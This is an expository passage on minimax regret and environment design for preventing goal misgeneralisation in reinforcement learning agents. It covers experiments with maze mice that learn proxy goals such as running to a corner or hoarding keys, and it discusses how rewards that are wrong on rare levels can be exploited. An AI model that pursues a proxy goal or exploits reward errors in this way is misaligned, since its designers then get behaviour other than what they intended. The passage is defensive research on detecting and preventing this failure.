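The difference disappears at ε = 0, because if every level has some probability in training, a policy with the best possible average return has no regret on any of them. The theorems therefore show that a policy that only approximately maximizes average return can have high regret on rare levels, not that average return is the wrong objective in principle.

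Whether minimax regret is better in practice depends on how much effort it takes to reach a worst-case tolerance of 0.01. One reason for optimism is that a generator that has found a few separating levels can include them in every update. If a learner instead trains on 256 random levels per update and α is 0.001, about three updates in four contain no separating level.

### When the learner cannot see the level

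The second theorem needs a correction when levels look alike, because V may then be positive. For a policy whose largest regret is at most V + ε, subtracting the irreducible regret gives

$$\max_{\pi'}U_{\Lambda}(\pi')-U_{\Lambda}(\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon+g(\Lambda),\qquad g(\Lambda)=V-\min_{\pi'}G(\pi',\Lambda)$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call g the irreducible regret gap. It measures how much more difficulty hidden information creates under the worst-case distribution than under the deployment distribution.

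The bound is weakest when the agent can easily tell from its observations what to do in deployment. When the level space includes the earlier T-mazes, V is 1. If deployment is an even mixture of the two T-mazes, the gap is 0 and the bound gives its full guarantee of ε. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes with rewards of up to 0.9, the gap is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

In intermediate cases, the guarantee still gives some protection against pursuit of the wrong goal. Suppose V is 0.3 because a few mazes force the mouse to guess, but in deployment the cheese is always in view. The mouse can then lose up to 0.31 on average. If it loses 0.8 each time it runs to the empty corner, it could do so in up to 38% of episodes. The round-by-round procedure in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* can reduce this loss by continuing to train on levels where regret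 is already below V.

### Experiments with cheese, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three games on a 13-by-13 grid, in which the mouse sees the whole maze:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top-left corner on ordinary levels and in a random place on separating ones.
- In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary levels have the cheese on the dish and separating levels usually have them apart. Reaching either one ends the episode, but only the cheese gives a reward.
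- In Keys and Chests, each key opens one chest and only chests give rewards. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it pays to collect every key. Most separating levels have more keys than the mouse can use, with 10 keys and 3 chests, and collecting them all wastes time.

The researchers varied α, the share of separating levels in the training distribution, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, and also used α = 0 and α = 1. They compared domain randomisation with two replay methods, robust PLR and ACCEL, and tested the policies on separating levels. The replay methods used either an estimated or an exact regret score. The estimate is the highest return the learner has achieved on a level minus its current average return there. For the exact score, a program computes the best achievable return.

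The table shows roughly how common separating levels had to be for each method to learn the true goal. The smallest nonzero share tested was 0.001%.

| Game | Domain randomisation | ACCEL, exact score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 10% | 0.001% |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1% | 0.001% |
| Keys and Chests | 10% | 0.001% |

In Cheese in the Corner, robust PLR and ACCEL both succeeded at 1% with either score. Robust PLR with the estimated score was generally the weakest of the replay versions. The researchers also checked that the failures were due to goal misgeneralisation. The failing policies still did well on ordinary levels, and on separating levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they needed.

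ACCEL's result at 0.001% is striking because random sampling supplies so few separating levels. A run of 200 million training steps includes about 1.6 million new random levels, of which only about 16 separate the goals. ACCEL can make more of them because its edits in the main experiments change the walls or the mouse's starting position but leave the cheese where it is.

Longer training made domain randomisation only slightly more robust. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.001, it gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. But even after 1.5 billion steps, it was less robust across the range of α than most replay versions were after 200 million. The scoring episodes increased the time for a replay run of 200 million steps from about 40 minutes to about 80.

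The researchers designed Cheese on a Dish to encourage the mistake. The mouse's observation has one layer marking the cheese and six identical layers marking the dish. With only one dish layer, every method was fairly robust even at small α. Extra layers made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but had little effect on the replay methods. Training therefore seems more likely to find a policy with the wrong goal when the proxy is easier to perceive.

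The researchers tested policies in one maze with the cheese at 122 different positions. More advanced methods and higher values of α produced policies that succeeded at more positions, but some of these policies still failed at certain positions, so they were not true minimax regret policies.

Training against a generator that lowers return did not help. For most values of α in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the generator's buffer were unsolvable, compared with 18% of random ordinary levels. The resulting policies did badly even on ordinary levels.

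### When the regret estimate favours the wrong levels

In Keys and Chests, domain randomisation beat ACCEL when ACCEL used the estimated score. The estimate depends on the learner having achieved a high return on the level at least once, which rarely happens by chance when there are only three chests.

For example, suppose the mouse can open three chests on each of two levels, for a return of 3 without discounting.

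| Level | Average return | Highest return so far | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10 chests | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Separating, 3 chests | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The separating level has the higher true regret, but the generator tends to select the ordinary one. In the experiment, the generator did not raise the share of separating levels above their share in the training distribution, though it did in the other games. This affected ACCEL more than robust PLR, apparently because ACCEL's edits also produce more of the levels that the estimate ranks too high. With the exact score, ACCEL succeeded at every positive α, so the failure came from the estimate rather than the objective. The MNA estimate from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, which did well in other mazes with keys, might help.

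### Edits that can move the cheese

If α is zero, random sampling finds no separating levels, and edits that leave the cheese in place cannot create any. The researchers therefore tried four kinds of editing, each of which made 12 changes to a copied level.

| Type of edit | What can happen to the cheese | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving (main experiments) | stays where it is | robust at small positive α |
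| Always redrawn | after every edit, away from the corner with probability α | less robust |
| Sometimes redrawn | as above, but in about 65% of edits | in between |
| Unrestricted | moves to a random place | robust even at α = 0 |

The first three rows show that it helps to copy a rare level without losing the feature that makes it useful. If α is 0.001 and every edit redraws the cheese's position, nearly every copy of a separating maze has the cheese back in the corner.

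Unrestricted edits succeeded with both regret scores, even though the original training distribution contained no separating levels. For this to work, the designer had to let edits change the position of the cheese, but could do so without knowing that the corner is a proxy.

### Levels the simulator cannot produce

The theorem covers only deployment levels inside Θ. If the simulator can place the cheese only in the corner, a mouse that always takes the shortest route to the corner has zero regret on every level. Its policy is therefore optimal under minimax regret, even though it pursues the wrong goal.

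*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the training environment cannot separate the intended objective from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other objective in new situations.

Partial coverage sometimes helps in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice on separating levels where the cheese was always within a small square around the corner, then tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomisation did badly for every size of square. The replay methods showed the separating levels more often, and in some cases the mice learned to follow the cheese across the whole maze. No theorem guarantees this, because most of the test levels had zero probability in training.

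For levels outside Θ, a designer could try to predict which goal the policy will pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach, testing agents from over 100 training pipelines, each on over 250 environments unlike those in training. Alternatively, the agent could detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help, as in a 2024 study led by Tu Trinh, though asking carries a penalty.

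### Rewards that are wrong on rare levels

Minimax regret also needs a correct reward on the levels that separate the goals, which are often the levels the designer has thought about least. Suppose a bug affects one maze in 1,000 and gives the mouse a reward of 1 for reaching a water bowl and nothing for reaching the cheese. A policy trained for average return can ignore the bowl and lose only 0.001 in average return. With minimax regret and a tolerance of 0.01, the mouse has to go to the bowl in nearly every affected maze, and the generator will keep showing these mazes until the mouse does.

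The effect of such errors depends on their size. If the written reward and the intended one give returns that differ by at most κ for every policy and level, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}_{\text{intended}}(\pi,\theta)\;\le\;\mathrm{Regret}_{\text{written}}(\pi,\theta)+2\kappa$$

because the error can affect both the best return and the policy's own. A small error everywhere does little harm to this bound. In the mazes with the bug, however, κ is 1, and the bound guarantees nothing about the intended goal.

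A reward function can also be wrong because it rewards a means to the goal. In Keys and Chests, a designer might add a small reward for each key to speed up learning. Collecting unnecessary keys would then be part of the specified goal, and minimax regret would no longer discourage it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that confusing means and ends even slightly can cause severe misalignment. Environments are vulnerable if an agent can rarely visit high-reward states but can often visit low-reward states that help it reach them.

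Rewards learned from human judgements carry a similar risk. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. If the relation between the two changes in deployment, optimising the reward can favour outputs that score well but are not acceptable. The paper gives an example in which training on such a reward lowers the true acceptance rate, although the reward looked accurate in training.

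Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that minimax regret should become more useful as AI systems improve, because more capable systems will be better at finding rare levels with high regret. But a generator that is better at finding those levels will also be better at finding errors in the reward. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain on rare levels and encourage behaviour that is safe under that uncertainty.

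### Whether a shortfall is harmful

A regret bound limits how much better the policy could have done, but a policy with high regret may still be useful and one with low regret may do harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore compare a policy with two other values. The baseline value, written here as U₀, is the expected return if the designer deploys no agent. The orthogonal value, U⊥, is the expected return if events follow a very simple pattern that has nothing to do with what people want. For η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

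$$U(\pi)\;\le\;\eta\,U_{\perp}+(1-\eta)\,U_0$$

In the grid-world example, people have already moved the world close to a desirable state and continue to improve it, so U₀ is about 7.8, while U⊥ is 0. Suppose the best agent could achieve 9. A policy with a regret of 1 scores 8, which is better than deploying nothing. A policy with a regret of 5 scores 4 and loses about half of the baseline value.

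A designer who can estimate the baseline can combine it with the deployment bound. If the best policy beats the baseline by at least ε + g on the deployment levels, deploying the minimax regret policy is no worse on average than deploying nothing. If the best policy is only slightly better than the baseline, even a small regret can make deploying the policy worse than deploying nothing.

### Keeping levels close to a target distribution

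A large level space Θ is more likely to cover deployment, but it can also include levels that teach the learner to ignore useful cues. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) studied this in *DRED*, using a grid world where the learner sees only the tiles next to it. In the target levels, moss indicates that the goal is near and lava that it is far away. The simulator can also produce levels where these cues are uninformative or misleading.

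For example, suppose the learner must choose between a mossy corridor and a bare one, and receives a reward of 1 if the goal is in the corridor it chooses and 0 otherwise. If the goal is always in the mossy corridor, choosing that corridor has no regret. If Θ also contains levels with the goal in the bare corridor, the learner can't tell the two kinds of level apart, and the minimax regret policy chooses between the corridors with equal probability. V is then 0.5, and so is the irreducible regret gap for the target levels. Adding the extra levels therefore halves the learner's expected return in deployment.

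DRED (data-regularised environment design) starts from a sample of target levels, 512 in the experiments. Training on these alone risks overfitting, because the learner can recognise individual levels and memorise what to do. In an earlier test on the Procgen games with 200 training levels, a simple classifier could identify the current level from the network's internal state 49% of the time. Choosing levels where the learner mispredicted its own return reduced this to 35%. DRED therefore adds new levels that resemble the sample:

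1. Before training, a generative network learns to compress the sample levels into short codes and reconstruct them.
2. During training, the program blends the codes of two sample levels and turns the result into a new level.
3. The learner plays the new level without training on it. The level enters the buffer if the learner solves it at least once and its score is high enough.
4. The learner trains on levels from the buffer. At first these are almost all from the original sample, and generated levels become more common over time.

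DRED scores levels by the errors in the learner's predictions rather than by regret, so it has no minimax regret guarantee. It is designed to do well on the target distribution and on unusual levels that follow the same rules.

Garcin and colleagues compared DRED with four other methods: replay on the 512 levels, domain randomisation, robust PLR and ACCEL. They trained each method five times. On 2,048 new target levels, DRED's returns were 1.2 times those of the next best method. On 448 unusual levels that followed the same rules, it solved twice as many as domain randomisation, which came second. On 216 levels with nine times the area, it solved three times as many as the next best method.

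Robust PLR and ACCEL did poorly on the original 512 levels as well as on new ones, which suggests that the cause was a shift in the training levels rather than overfitting. Starting ACCEL from the 512 target levels did not prevent the shift, because its edits soon produced very different levels. A version of DRED that used ACCEL's edits instead of the generative network did much better because it trained mainly on the original levels at first, but it still did worse than the full method.

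*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) notes that choosing levels adaptively adds a second source of change to training, since the learner's behaviour is already changing the data. *PROWL* (2026) uses an adversary to find situations in which a world model, a network that predicts what happens next in an environment, makes large errors. When the constraints keeping its behaviour realistic were too weak, the adversary mostly found errors by swinging the camera wildly, and training on these did little to improve the model elsewhere. These experiments used only one run per setting.

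Keeping levels close to a sample can weaken the protection against goal misgeneralisation. If one target level in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner, a sample of 512 has a 60% chance of containing none. A generative network trained on such a sample would probably keep putting the cheese in the corner. In the grid world, following the moss works only as long as moss predicts the goal in deployment. If that relation changes, moss becomes a proxy like the corner. The designer cannot tell from a sample of the target distribution which regularities will last, and so has to decide which ones the generator may break.
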